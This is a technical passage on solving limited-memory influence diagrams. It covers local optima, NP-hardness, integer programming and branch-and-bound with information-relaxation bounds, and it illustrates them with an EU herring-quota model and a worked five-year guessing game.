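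Madsen and Nilsson (2013) explain in *Solving Influence Diagrams using HUGIN, Shafer-Shenoy and Lazy Propagation* that a diagram with no-forgetting is always soluble, and that one backward round from uniform policies is enough to find an optimal strategy. The urn game would also be soluble if each player could see the urn, even though nobody remembers earlier moves, because everything that happened before would be irrelevant to the player's choice once the number of balls was known. Removing superfluous links can also make a diagram soluble, so Lauritzen and Nilsson's test alternates between removing links and looking for extremal decisions.

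The fishing LIMID fails the test at the first step because none of its five quotas is extremal. The fifth quota affects only U5, but the forgotten third quota also influences U5 through the unobserved V4 and V5. Each of the four earlier quotas also affects later utilities through the same stocks. Removing superfluous links does not help, because every remembered variable gives some information about the present stock. Single policy updating is therefore not guaranteed to reach this LIMID's optimum, and its result is a lower bound on both that optimum and the full-memory one.

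How often the procedure misses the global optimum depends on the problem. Hankimaa and colleagues tried a version of it on 50 randomly generated pig problems with six decisions, none of them soluble. Starting from a random strategy, it found the global optimum in 49 of them within eight seconds. Every variable in these problems has two states, and each decision depends on one test result, so the results provide little evidence about how well the procedure works for policies with 10,000 scenarios.

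A solver can run the procedure from many starting points and keep the best result. It can also change more than one policy at a time, which would solve the two-player urn game from any start. *Optimization of information structures in influence diagrams* (Terho, 2022) mentions approximation algorithms by Mauá and Cozman that search a wider neighbourhood of strategies by changing several policies at once.

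### How hard limited-memory problems are

The local optima are a sign that finding the best strategy is hard. Mauá and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a LIMID has a strategy with expected utility above a given number, even if the treewidth is 2, no variable has more than three states, and the graph has no loops when arrow directions are ignored. The urn game meets all these conditions. The partition problem asks whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums, and their proof turns any instance of it into a diagram shaped like the urn game.

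Limiting memory thus doesn't make the problem easy, but it does make strategies easier to check. For a LIMID of small treewidth, one can write down a strategy and compute its expected utility quickly, so the problem is in NP. With full memory, a strategy may be exponentially long, and finding an optimal one is PSPACE-complete when observations are imperfect.

Settling for a nearly optimal strategy may not help either. Suppose that utilities are never negative, variables may have any number of states, and a diagram is specified by θ probabilities and utilities. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a fraction 2^−θ of the optimal expected utility on every diagram of bounded treewidth. For a diagram specified by 100 numbers, that fraction is about 10^−30.

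Mauá and colleagues give a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme for the case where the number of states is bounded as well as the treewidth. For any chosen error ε, it finds a strategy whose expected utility, multiplied by 1 + ε, is at least the optimum, in time polynomial in the size of the diagram and in 1/ε. The scheme limits the number of partial strategies it keeps by discarding those that are nearly equal to one it has kept. Its bound on that number is a power whose exponent is twice the number of entries in the tables it passes along. For the fishing LIMID, some of these tables have 100,000 entries, so the guarantee is useless there even though the number of states is fixed at ten.

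### Searching for the best limited-memory strategy

The approximation scheme is a variant of an exact algorithm in the same paper. The exact algorithm removes variables one by one, but keeps a set of partial strategies instead of the usual single table of results. Each partial strategy has a table of probabilities and a table of utilities rescaled to between 0 and 1. If every entry in one partial strategy's tables is at least as large as the corresponding entry in another's, the algorithm drops the other. This is safe because all later operations add and multiply non-negative numbers, so the dropped strategy could never end up with a higher expected utility than the one kept.

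A decision with many scenarios would still need an enormous initial set. For example, a decision with ten options, made after observing four three-state variables, has 81 scenarios and 10^81 policies. Mauá and colleagues therefore replace such a decision with 81 decisions, one per scenario, each with ten options. The new model has the same maximum expected utility, and the algorithm starts from 81 short lists.

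They tested the algorithm on 1,620 random LIMIDs with 5 to 50 decisions. With a 12-hour limit per diagram, it solved about 96%, while an earlier method by Cassio de Campos and Qiang Ji solved about 68%. The largest diagrams had 150 nodes, including the utilities. The algorithm solved diagrams with up to 10^64 strategies, compared with 10^25 for the earlier method. The set of partial strategies never grew beyond a million, so dropping the inferior ones removed nearly all of the search.

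Whether the exact algorithm can solve a problem depends much more on the size of the policies than on the size of the diagram. When a decision and the variables it could depend on had up to 64 combinations of states, the algorithm solved none of the 60 test problems. In the fishing LIMID, a late quota and its four remembered variables have 100,000 combinations, and there are 10^31,010 strategies. With ε at 0.1, the approximation scheme solved only six problems that the exact algorithm could not, failed on two that the exact algorithm solved, and was slower on most of the rest.

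Another approach is to hand the whole problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Ahti Salo and colleagues developed one such method, Decision Programming, which writes a LIMID as a mixed-integer linear program. This is an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, in which some variables must be whole numbers. In the version by Hankimaa and colleagues, the program has

- a variable z(d | s) for each decision, option and scenario, equal to 1 if the policy picks d in s and 0 otherwise;
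- a variable x(o) between 0 and 1 for each complete course of events o, which can be positive only if the policies pick every choice in o.

The program maximises Σ_o p(o) · U(o) · x(o), where p(o) is the product of the chance probabilities along o. It requires each policy to pick one option in each scenario and the probabilities p(o) · x(o) to sum to 1.

The solver finds the optimum by branch and bound. It gets its first upper limit by letting the z variables take fractional values, which makes the problem easy, and then fixes variables one after another. On 50 random pig problems with five decisions, the limit from Salo's formulation was typically 26 times the optimal value. The formulation of Hankimaa and colleagues reduced this to 1.21 times and cut the number of constraints from 524,298 to 131,102. Starting the solver from the strategy found by single policy updating made almost no difference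 to the running time, which suggests that the upper limit slowed the solver more than a lack of good strategies did.

The main advantage of these programs is that they accept constraints on the whole strategy. The EU could require that the probability of a collapsed herring stock in year five stay below 5%, by limiting the sum of p(o) · x(o) over all courses of events that end in collapse. Single policy updating has no natural way to enforce such a limit, because it changes one policy at a time and the limit depends on all of them. Hankimaa and colleagues use constraints in a model of preventive care for heart disease, in which a doctor may order two tests before deciding on statins but may not order the same test twice. An earlier analysis compared six testing plans fixed in advance, while the program chooses among all permitted plans, including those six.

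The integer program needs a variable for every course of events, whatever the treewidth. A pig problem with n decisions has 2^(3n+1) courses of events, which is 65,536 for five decisions, and the fishing model has 10^15. No solver can store 10^15 variables, although the largest clique in the fishing LIMID has only a million entries. Terho lists one alternative, by Axel Parmentier and colleagues, that builds the integer program on a variant of the strong junction tree, whose tables cover cliques instead of whole courses of events. Terho, Oliveira and colleagues published another linear formulation in 2026.

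### Decisions without a last year

Fishing continues after five years, and a quota rule that stays the same every year would be easier to explain than five separate tables. *A Markovian Model for Carcinoid Tumors* (van Gerven and Díez, 2010) uses dynamic LIMIDs for problems of this kind. The diagram repeats its structure each period, possibly forever, and utilities are discounted by a fixed factor per period.

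Single policy updating does not carry over well when one rule applies in every year, because changing the quota for one scenario also changes what happens in later years, including how often the other scenarios arise and what follows them. The solver can no longer choose the best quota for each scenario separately. It would have to compare whole policies, and the short memory described above allows 10^10,000 of them. Van Gerven and Díez instead change one entry of the policy at a time and keep the change if the expected utility rises. One round needs only 100,000 evaluations, ten for each of 10,000 scenarios, but the search has more local optima where it can stop.

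The search uses simulated annealing to escape local maxima. It accepts a change that lowers the expected utility by an amount a with probability exp(−a/T). The temperature T starts high and falls slowly, so the search explores widely at first and accepts almost only improvements by the end.

Their application is chemotherapy for an aggressive tumour, with a choice every three months between no treatment, a reduced dose and a standard dose. The policy can use the patient's general health, the number of recent periods with treatment (up to three), and whether the patient has ever had severe bone-marrow depression, a dangerous side effect. These variables allow about 1.2 × 10^19 policies. Twenty runs of simulated annealing from random starts all gave the same strategy, and changing single entries afterwards raised its expected utility only from 1.795 to 1.798. In the final strategy, treatment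 depends on the patient's health and past bone-marrow depression, but not on the number of recent treatments. The doctors who worked on the model confirmed that they treat patients this way. This gives the model some support, but a physician had also chosen which variables the policy could use.

The same diagram can also serve as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the policy depends on the belief state. Van Gerven and Díez therefore describe dynamic LIMIDs and belief-state models as two ways of evaluating almost the same model. The belief state summarises the record, so this approach needs no memory variables for past observations. But a rule based on a patient's health and one past side effect is much easier to follow than one based on a probability distribution over tumour sizes. A dynamic LIMID can also have several decisions in one period, such as whether to test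 and then whether to treat, which the standard belief-state model handles awkwardly.

According to van Gerven and Díez, a dynamic LIMID generally loses a lot of expected utility without memory variables. They leave open which way of evaluating a model with memory variables gives better results. In principle, an exact belief-state solution does at least as well as any rule based on the same record, because it can imitate that rule. The open question is therefore about approximate solvers, which van Gerven and Díez did not compare on the tumour model.

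### Choosing which links to keep

Someone has to decide what each decision maker remembers. Wu and colleagues prefer memory states partly because turning an influence diagram into a LIMID may take expert knowledge and has no unique result. In the fishing model, even if the memory is no larger than before, the fifth quota could depend on the fifth test and any three of the eight earlier tests and quotas, which gives 56 possibilities. There are 20 for the fourth quota and 4 for the third, so 4,480 different LIMIDs have policies of the same size.

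In Terho's approach, the modeller lists the links that could be added to each decision and their costs, and a mixed-integer program selects the links and the policies together. Adding a decision node for every possible link would multiply the number of courses of events with each node, so Terho's programs instead use constraints that stop a strategy from using information from links that were not selected. He compared three versions on variants of the oil wildcatter's problem and on a monitoring problem with several agents. The fastest at every size constrains the policies directly, so that a choice cannot vary with a variable whose link is missing. All three versions still have to list the courses of events, so they are not feasible for the fishing model.

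There, the practical method is to solve several LIMIDs by single policy updating and compare the results. Adding a link can't lower the best achievable expected utility, but it can lower the value the procedure finds if the search in the larger diagram stops at a worse local optimum. The solver can prevent this by starting the larger diagram from the best strategy found for the smaller one, ignoring the new variable. Every update then keeps or raises the expected utility, and the EU could follow the strategy that produces any increase.

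## Assuming more knowledge than there will be

Adding a link usually makes a policy larger, but it can make the policy far smaller if it lets the decision maker observe a single variable that accounts for everything they could learn from the old record. They then no longer need the record.

The EU has no exact count of last year's stock, but a modeller can add a link from V_{i−1} to FV_i, as if the EU received one each year before setting the quota. The EU would then know V4 before setting the fifth quota. Every path from an older test, quota or stock to U5 passes through V4 or FV4 on its way to V5, so knowing both blocks those paths. The required past shrinks from nine variables to three (V4, FV4 and T5), which reduces the number of scenarios for the fifth quota from a billion to 1,000.

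The cliques shrink too. V5 is the only stock still hidden when the EU sets the fifth quota, so the solver removes it first, which involves V5, V4, FV4, T5 and FV5. After removing FV5 and T5, it can remove V4, whose only remaining neighbours are V3, FV3, T4 and FV4. No step involves more than five variables. The largest clique has 100,000 entries and the whole strategy covers 4,010 scenarios, the same as in the blocked model, because the stock V_{i−1} replaces the test T_{i−1}. Unlike blocking, the new link doesn't change how the herring respond to fishing, but it overstates what the EU will know.

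The modeller can also choose how late the count arrives:

| From year two on, the EU knows every stock up to | The fifth quota depends on | Scenarios for the fifth quota | Entries in the largest clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| this year's, V_i | V5 | 10 | 1,000 |
| last year's, V_{i−1} | V4, FV4, T5 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| the year before last's, V_{i−2} | V3, FV3, T4, FV4, T5 | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
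| none | all nine recorded variables | 1,000,000,000 | 100,000,000,000 |

If the EU gets its counts sooner, it knows everything it would know with later counts, and more. The maximum expected utility therefore never rises from one row to the next, and it reaches the true value in the last row.

### Replacing tests with what they measure

In one of Jensen's examples, a decision maker chooses D1 now and will see seven tests of one hidden variable, B, before she chooses D2. Jensen suggests choosing D1 as if she would know B itself by then. His talk likewise replaces the twenty observations that made the first choice so hard to compute with C, the variable they all bear on. If every variable has two states, the policy for D2 has 8,388,608 scenarios with the twenty observations and 16 with C in their place.

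How much this distorts the first choice depends on how much the tests reveal together. Suppose B has two equally likely values and each test is right 80% of the time. The majority of seven tests is right 97% of the time, and twenty tests identify the value 99.8% of the time, so assuming full knowledge changes little. If each test is right only 55% of the time, seven of them identify B 61% of the time, and the assumption is badly wrong.

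### Choosing the links

*Information enhancement* (Jensen and Gatti, 2012) gives a systematic way to find useful links of this kind. Some links make the policy smaller and others make the approximation more accurate, as the example with two hidden chains in Jensen and Nielsen's survey shows. The last policy in that example depends on eleven variables. If the decision maker is assumed to know A3 and B3, the third variable in each chain, the policy depends on only those two and the two newest observations. If she is assumed to know B2 instead of B3, it depends on six variables. With ten states per variable, that means a million scenarios instead of 10,000, but the approximation is closer, because someone who knows B3 and the record has no use for B2, so B2 can never help her more than B3.

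A solver can also search for links automatically. *Solving Multistage Influence Diagrams using Branch-and-Bound Search* (Yuan, Wu and Hansen, 2012) uses a method by Nilsson and Höhle that works from the last decision to the first. For each decision, it finds the smallest set of variables that, together with the decision, d-separates the past from the utilities the decision can still affect. This is a minimum-cut problem on the moral graph, which fast algorithms can solve. When several sets are equally small, Yuan and colleagues take the one closest to the utilities because it gives the diagram that is easiest to solve, although another might give a tighter bound. In the fishing model, the smallest set is the present stock alone, so the method gives the first row of the table, where the approximation is crudest.

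### Why the result is an upper bound

The added knowledge is free information, which cannot lower the maximum expected utility, as the farmer's test illustrated. For any record before the fifth quota, an EU that can pick a quota for each value of V4 does at least as well as one that must pick a single quota for all of them. In the formula for the maximum expected utility, the new link moves the sum over V4 from the right of the maximum over FV5 to its left, and the maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima. The calculations for earlier years only add numbers, multiply them by probabilities or take maxima, so raising the fifth-year values cannot lower the first-year value. The same argument applies to each stock that the modeller reveals, and dropping the parts of the record that have become irrelevant does not change the value. The value of the altered diagram is thus an upper bound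 on the true maximum, while any limited-memory strategy gives a lower bound.

Operations researchers call the same technique an information relaxation. *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli, 2019) uses it to judge the quality of policies for problems that nobody can solve exactly.

### A policy that nobody can carry out

Unlike a LIMID, the altered diagram does not produce a complete strategy that the EU could follow. Its fifth policy gives a quota for each combination of V4, FV4 and T5, but the EU will never know V4. That policy is useful only for forecasting how well year five could go, so that the EU can choose earlier quotas. The first quota depends on T1 alone, as it does in reality, so the EU can apply it.

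As with blocking, the EU can work out each later quota from its actual record when the time comes, and assume extra knowledge only for the years after that. The early quotas can be optimal even if the bound is loose, as long as the extra knowledge adds about the same amount to the value of each of the ten options.

### Bounds that prune a search

The bound also helps with exact solution, because a branch-and-bound search needs an upper limit on the value of each option it has not yet explored. Suppose the search has fully explored one quota at a decision, and that quota is worth 7.2. If the altered diagram gives another quota an upper limit of 6.9, the search can skip that quota and everything after it. Skipping one first-year quota for one test result removes ten million fifth-year records.

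According to Yuan and colleagues, Judea Pearl proposed such a search for influence diagrams, but nobody implemented it because good limits were lacking. One earlier program used infinity as its limit, which excludes nothing. Yuan and colleagues' search takes both its limits and the probabilities of the next observation from the diagram with added links. It can use those probabilities because the links change what the decision maker knows but not the probability tables. After each new observation, it updates only the part of the junction tree that the observation affects.

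They tested the search on a robot that must reach a goal in a maze. Four sensors report whether there are walls around it, with some errors. These are the times for one of their two mazes, on a computer with three gigabytes of memory:

| Moves | Junction tree | Search with bounds | Search without bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | 0.7 s |
| 3 | 0.6 s | 1.8 s | 43 s |
| 4 | out of memory | 60 s | 48 min |
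| 5 | out of memory | 33 min | more than 3 hours |

The bounds made the search nearly fifty times faster with four moves, but adding a fifth move still increased the time more than thirtyfold. Much of this growth is unavoidable for this kind of search, because four sensors have 16 combined readings, all of them possible in every cell, so the part of the tree that contains the optimal strategy grows sixteenfold with each move. With error-free sensors and more predictable moves, many branches have probability zero, and the search solved seven moves in 37 minutes. In Hansen's tests on a similar maze, a solver based on belief states handled ten moves in under a second. A search over records makes more sense when the hidden state is too complex for such a solver.

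### The same search with limited memory

Arindam Khaled, Hansen and Yuan extended the method to LIMIDs in *Solving Limited-Memory Influence Diagrams Using Branch-and-Bound Search*. When two records differ only in things the decision maker has forgotten, their search merges them, so it explores a graph instead of a tree. This requires that nobody regain forgotten information. The search also splits into separate parts where decisions become independent. It again computes its bounds by assuming that the decision maker knows the present state.

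In their maze, the robot remembers its past moves but only its latest sensor readings. Solving for two moves took 109 milliseconds, and solving for ten took 50 minutes. Each further move added only 456 nodes to the optimal strategy, but each of the last few moves increased the solving time nearly fourfold. They also tried a game in which two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors, each unaware of what the other hears. Solving eight rounds took 53 minutes, while the published optimal solutions they cite stopped at four rounds. Random LIMIDs with 10 to 20 decisions took between 4 seconds and 16 minutes. The largest had up to 10^152 strategies, compared with 10^64 for the algorithm of Mauá and colleagues, which was tested on different problems.

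Khaled and colleagues do not measure the gap between their upper bounds and the true values, so the evidence on how tight the bounds are is indirect. In the maze, the search cut about 40% of the pruned branches because of the bounds and the rest because they had probability zero. In the tiger game, all the cuts came from the bounds. Khaled and colleagues describe the bounds as quite simple and expect better ones to speed up the search.

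The search may also not always find the best strategy. Suppose one player sees a fair coin and puts down a red or a blue marker. A partner sees only the marker, and both win if the partner names the coin correctly. If they agree that red means heads, they always win. But when the search, as Khaled and colleagues describe it, evaluates the later decision, it treats a remembered choice as carrying no information about the forgotten observation that led to it. It would give the partner an even chance of being right whatever the marker, and so value the game at one half. The robot's past moves carry information about its forgotten sensor readings in the same way. Under no-forgetting this problem doesn't arise, because the observation is still remembered.

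Integer programming bounds can also rely on added links. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) shows that letting the integer variables take fractional values produces a policy for a soluble relaxation of the original diagram, and that further constraints tighten the relaxation.

### Why early tests look worthless

These methods treat the extra knowledge as free, which distorts any decision about whether to pay for information. Suppose the farmer with fifty cows can buy his test for three cents. It raises his expected earnings by 4.8 cents, so he should buy it. But a modeller might simplify the problem by assuming that the farmer will know whether the milk is infected when he decides what to do with it. The farmer then expects just under $100 with or without the test, and buying it only loses him three cents. Under this assumption, no test is worth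 paying for, however accurate it is.

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, criticize solvers that plan as if all uncertainty will disappear after the next action, because such solvers have no reason to choose an action for the information it reveals. These solvers work well when the actions with the highest reward also happen to provide the necessary information. The extreme case is a problem in which the decision maker can give up some reward to see the true state, as in *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests* (2024). If a solver assumes that she will see the state anyway, its best policy is never to request it.

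That setting also shows how an upper bound can fail. Suppose there are two states, each equally likely at every step whatever came before. The decision maker gains 1 if her action matches the state and loses 1 if it doesn't. Learning each state one step late doesn't help her, so her expected gain is zero. But if she can pay 0.1 to see the present state, she gains 0.9 a step. The late information gives no upper bound here, because the proof requires the assumed knowledge to include everything she could actually learn.

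The opposite mistake is to wait for information that will never come. Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, describe a game with two equally likely hidden states. The player can guess the state, which ends the game and earns 1 if he is right, or wait. Each time he waits, the state switches with probability 0.2 and he learns nothing. His best plan is to guess at once, which is worth 0.5. Rewards shrink by a factor γ of at least 0.9 with each step, and the value of waiting depends on what the solver assumes:

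- If he will see the state after waiting, waiting is worth γ.
- If he will see it one step late, the state is still the same with probability 0.8, so waiting is worth 0.8γ.
- If he will see it two steps late, waiting twice is worth 0.68γ², since the state is the same after two steps with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

All of these are at least 0.55, so waiting always looks better than guessing. A player who re-solved any of these models at every step would wait forever and earn nothing.

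A longer delay never loosens the bound, and it has practical value even when it doesn't correct the decision. SARSOP, a leading solver for partially observable problems, starts from such bounds. When Krale and colleagues replaced its one-step delay with a two-step delay, it reached tight bounds sooner on a wide range of test problems, despite the extra computation. A solver can also assume full knowledge at only some points of the search and keep the real observations elsewhere, as in *Simplified POMDP Planning with an Alternative Observation Space and Formal Performance Guarantees* (2024). This method gives both upper and lower bounds on the value of each action. Assuming full knowledge at every point usually gives a bound too loose to identify the best action.

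In the fishing model, the EU gets its test readings whatever it does, but suppose it could pay for a larger survey in year one. A better estimate of V1 would improve the first quota and, through the EU's beliefs, the later quotas too. In the diagram that reveals last year's stock, the survey improves only the first quota, because the EU knows V1 by year two anyway. That diagram can also make a heavy first quota look safer than it is, because in it the EU learns by year three exactly what the quota did to the stock and can cut back if necessary, whereas the real EU will have only its test readings.

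## A worked example of the loss

In a ten-year version of the fishing model, assuming limited memory gives a lower bound on the maximum expected utility and assuming extra knowledge gives an upper bound, but nobody can compute the true value between them. The following made-up problem is small enough to check by hand.

A hidden state is either high or low with equal probability. Every year for five years, a test reads the state correctly with probability 0.8, independently of its errors in other years. The decision maker sees each reading and then guesses the state. She earns 1 point for each correct guess but does not learn her score until the end. Her guesses affect only her score, so the required past contains only the readings.

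### A state that never changes

In case A, the state stays the same for all five years. This is like the unchanging stock for which the blocked model gave 4 points instead of 4.33. Each high reading multiplies the odds of a high state by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each low reading divides them by 4. After h high and l low readings the odds are 4^(h−l) to 1, so the best guess is whichever reading is in the majority, and a tie makes both guesses equally good. With full memory, the probabilities of a right guess are:

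- Year one: 0.8
- Year two: 0.8² + ½ · 2 · 0.8 · 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8
- Year three: 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896
- Year four: 0.8⁴ + 4 · 0.8³ · 0.2 + ½ · 6 · 0.8² · 0.2² = 0.4096 + 0.4096 + 0.0768 = 0.896
- Year five: 0.8⁵ + 5 · 0.8⁴ · 0.2 + 10 · 0.8³ · 0.2² = 0.3277 + 0.4096 + 0.2048 = 0.942

The total is 4.334 points. The second and fourth tests add nothing, because a reading that follows an odd number of others can turn a majority into a tie but can't reverse it.

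The table compares this with several ways of remembering less, and with a decision maker who learns last year's true state. The count is the number of high readings minus the number of low ones. When it is clipped at ±2, a high reading leaves a count of +2 unchanged, and a low reading leaves a count of −2 unchanged.

| What she knows when she guesses | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
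|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This year's test only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.000 |
| The last two tests | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.000 |
| The count, clipped at ±1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.856 | 4.152 |
| The last three tests | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 4.288 |
| The count, clipped at ±2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.934 | 4.326 |
| All the tests | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.942 | 4.334 |
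| This year's test and last year's state | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.800 |

The clipped count with five states leads to a worse guess on only two of the 32 possible sequences of five readings. After three highs followed by two lows, the count has risen only to 2 and then fallen to 0, so she tosses a coin although high is the better guess. After three lows followed by two highs, the count is also 0, and she tosses a coin although low is the better guess. If the state is high, these sequences have probabilities 0.02048 and 0.00512. The coin toss is right half the time on each, whereas the better guess would always be right on the first and always wrong on the second. The probability of a right guess in year five is therefore 0.94208 − 0.01024 + 0.00256 = 0.9344.

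Suppose a modeller had solved only the version with three tests and the version that reveals last year's state. They would know only that forgetting loses at most 4.8 − 4.288 = 0.512 points. The true loss is 0.046, about one eleventh of that limit.

Revealing the state later tightens the upper bound, to 4.6 with a delay of two years, 4.496 with three and 4.392 with four.

### Which summary to keep

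The 32 possible sequences in year five give only six different counts: −5, −3, −1, 1, 3 and 5. The count determines the odds, so it summarizes the record exactly. After n tests it has n + 1 possible values, so twenty tests give 21 counts, compared with 1,048,576 sequences.

A window of recent tests makes worse use of the same amount of memory. Someone who guesses from the last three tests carries two old readings into each new year, which takes four memory states. Four states are enough to earn the full 4.334 if she stores the count of highs minus lows instead. After three tests, that count is −3, −1, 1 or 3. After four, she needs to know only whether high is ahead, low is ahead or they are level, since a lead of two or more survives the fifth test. In this case, the first three tests are worth exactly as much as the last three.

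That scheme gives its memory states a different meaning each year, which an influence diagram allows because every decision has its own policy. Engineers who study inference with limited memory usually require one rule for all time, since a device that knows the date must store it. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) reviews what such a rule can achieve when the readings never stop. For this test, the lowest possible error with S memory states is 1/(4^(S−1) + 1), by a formula of Hellman and Cover, or 1/257 for five states. The count clipped at ±2 is wrong 3.8% of the time in the long run, about ten times as often. A better rule uses the same five states, but at either end it moves back only if the reading points the other way and a heavily biased coin also allows it. Over five years, though, staying longer in the end states doesn't help. A decision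 maker who never leaves an end state earns 4.319 points, slightly less than with the clipped count.

### When forgetting costs nothing

In case B the state can change. Each year it stays the same with probability 0.7 and otherwise switches. However much the decision maker remembers, she can't be more than 70% sure of this year's state before she sees the new reading. Suppose she is 70% sure the state is high and the test reads low. The weight for high is 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.14 and the weight for low is 0.3 · 0.8 = 0.24, so she should still guess low. Her best guess therefore always matches the test, and she earns 0.8 points a year on average, or 4 in all, whether or not she remembers earlier years.

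We could have found this from the bounds, without an exact solution. If she learned last year's true state, her forecast would give one of the two states a probability of exactly 0.7, and she would still follow this year's test. The upper bound is therefore 4, the same as the lower bound from using this year's test alone.

With persistence 0.9, memory starts to help in year three. If the first two readings are both high, the probability of a high state in year three is 0.8354, so she should guess high even if the third test reads low. The first two readings agree with probability 0.644. When they don't, the test is the better guide. The probability of a right guess is therefore

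0.644 · 0.8354 + 0.356 · 0.8 = 0.8228,

compared with 0.8 from the test alone. In years four and five it rises to 0.8282 and 0.8306.

| Five-year total when the state persists with probability | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| This year's test only, or the last two | 4.000 | 4.000 | 4.000 |
| The last three tests | 4.000 | 4.068 | 4.288 |
| All the tests | 4.000 | 4.082 | 4.334 |
| This year's test and last year's state | 4.000 | 4.400 | 4.800 |

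The graph has the same arrows for persistence 0.7 and 0.9, so d-separation can't distinguish a problem where the past has no value from one where it is worth 2% of the total.

Past readings can change the guess only if the state persists with probability above 0.84. Suppose a run of high readings has raised the forecast to 0.8, which makes it as reliable as the test. Another high reading raises the belief to 0.64/0.68 = 0.941, and if the state persists with probability 0.84, the next forecast is 0.8 again. If the persistence is lower, the forecast never exceeds 0.8, however long the run. In general, if the test is wrong with probability q, past readings can change a guess only if the state switches with probability below q(1 − q).

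Communication engineers faced the same question when recovering a signal from a noisy channel. Devore's *A note on the observation of a Markov source through a noisy channel* (1974) gives conditions under which a receiver should decode each symbol of a two-state signal on its own. Ordentlich and Weissman's *On the optimality of symbol-by-symbol filtering and denoising* (2006) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise. They call the simplest such rule "say-what-you-see".

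### Old readings that are worth less

At persistence 0.9, the plain count is no longer an exact summary, because the order of the readings matters. After three high readings and one low one, the forecast of a high state in year five depends on when the low one came:

| Year of the low reading | Forecast of a high state in year five |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.59 |

The decision maker should ignore a low fifth reading only in the first two rows. If she followed the majority of all five readings, she would be right with probability 0.7998, slightly less often than if she followed the fifth alone.

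A better summary gives older readings less weight. Each year, she multiplies her score by 0.7, then adds 1 for a high reading or subtracts 1 for a low one, and guesses high if the result is positive. This gives the best guess for every possible record in all five years, so there is no loss. Any factor between 0.67 and 0.77 works equally well.

*Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (Eberhard, Muehlebach and Vernade, 2025) studies summaries of this kind for programs that learn from experience. It also uses a two-state example, where old readings should fade slowly when the test is unreliable and the state rarely changes. Its main example is a corridor where a signal at the entrance shows which way to turn at the far end. A window of recent observations helps there only if it is as long as the corridor, and the difficulty of learning from such windows grows exponentially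 with that length. With a fading summary, the difficulty grows only polynomially.

A fading score doesn't by itself make a policy table smaller. The 16 possible records before year five give 16 different scores, and Eberhard and colleagues prove that under mild conditions such a score preserves the whole record. The policy gets smaller by using a simple rule, such as "guess high if the score is positive", instead of a separate entry for each score. To use the score as a history variable with few states, a modeller would have to round it.

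### Wrong beliefs and wrong decisions

Forgetting nearly always changes the decision maker's beliefs, but it lowers her expected score only when it changes her decision. At persistence 0.7, suppose the readings are high, high and low. With full memory, she gives the high state a probability of 0.31. If she remembers only the last reading, she gives it 0.20. She guesses low either way, so the 0.11 difference doesn't affect her expected score. At persistence 0.9, the same readings give 0.56 with full memory and 0.20 without. Forgetting now changes her guess from high to low, which lowers her expected score by 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12 points.

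In this game, a small error in belief can cause only a small loss. Her guess changes only if the exact and approximate beliefs lie on opposite sides of one half, and then the loss is at most twice the difference between them. With higher stakes, a much smaller error matters more. Suppose a heavy herring quota brings in 1 extra point this year but loses 50 if the stock is close to collapse. If the exact probability of that is 0.03, the heavy quota loses half a point on average. If forgetting makes the probability look like 0.01, the heavy quota seems to gain half a point, so an error of 0.02 leads to the wrong quota.

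In *Value-Directed Belief State Approximation for POMDPs*, Poupart and Boutilier (2013) judge an approximate belief by the expected utility it loses rather than by its distance from the exact belief. In their example, one machine stamps two parts, and a fault in the machine probably spoils both. Treating the parts as independent is a large error in belief, but it loses no expected utility if the later decisions about each part are separate. For each optimal plan, their method finds the other plans that the approximation could lead the decision maker to choose instead, and uses the differences in value to bound the loss. This requires solving the problem first, with up to a quadratic increase in solution time.

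### What the guessing game leaves out

The guesses do not change the state. *Myopic Value of Information in Influence Diagrams* (2013) calls a decision that affects no chance node "non-intervening". Each of the five guesses can therefore be solved on its own, and a poor forecast of the fifth guess can't make the first guess worse. The losses in the tables apply to a decision maker who really forgets. One who plans with an approximation but consults her full record each year would lose nothing in this game.

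Quotas are different because this year's catch changes next year's stock. To choose the first quota, the EU has to forecast how well it will manage the stock afterwards, and an approximation distorts that forecast. Suppose the first test wrongly reads high, and the EU is considering a large quota. If the stock turns out to be weak, the real EU will have a low reading and its own record of a large catch in year two, so it will probably cut the quota.

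A model in which the EU forgets last year's catch doesn't allow for this. In that model, the EU responds to a doubtful second reading the same way after a heavy catch as after a light one, so the model predicts that overfishing will often continue. That prediction makes the heavy first quota look worse and may make the EU too cautious. A model that reveals last year's stock instead makes the heavy quota look safer than it is, and even consulting the full record in year two can't undo the first catch.

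Forgetting probably lowers the predicted value of heavy quotas more than light ones, because a depleted stock leaves less room for mistakes. Forgetting can therefore rank the ten first-year quotas in the wrong order, which Jensen says an approximation must not do.

Fisheries research has a close parallel to the model that reveals last year's stock. Memarzadeh and Boettiger (2018), in *Resolving the measurement uncertainty paradox in ecological management*, describe earlier analyses in which managers measure the stock exactly, and the stock then changes at random before they set the quota. Because every measurement is exact, uncertainty never builds up from year to year. Analyses of this type concluded that managers should raise quotas when they are less certain about the stock, which contradicts the usual advice of caution.

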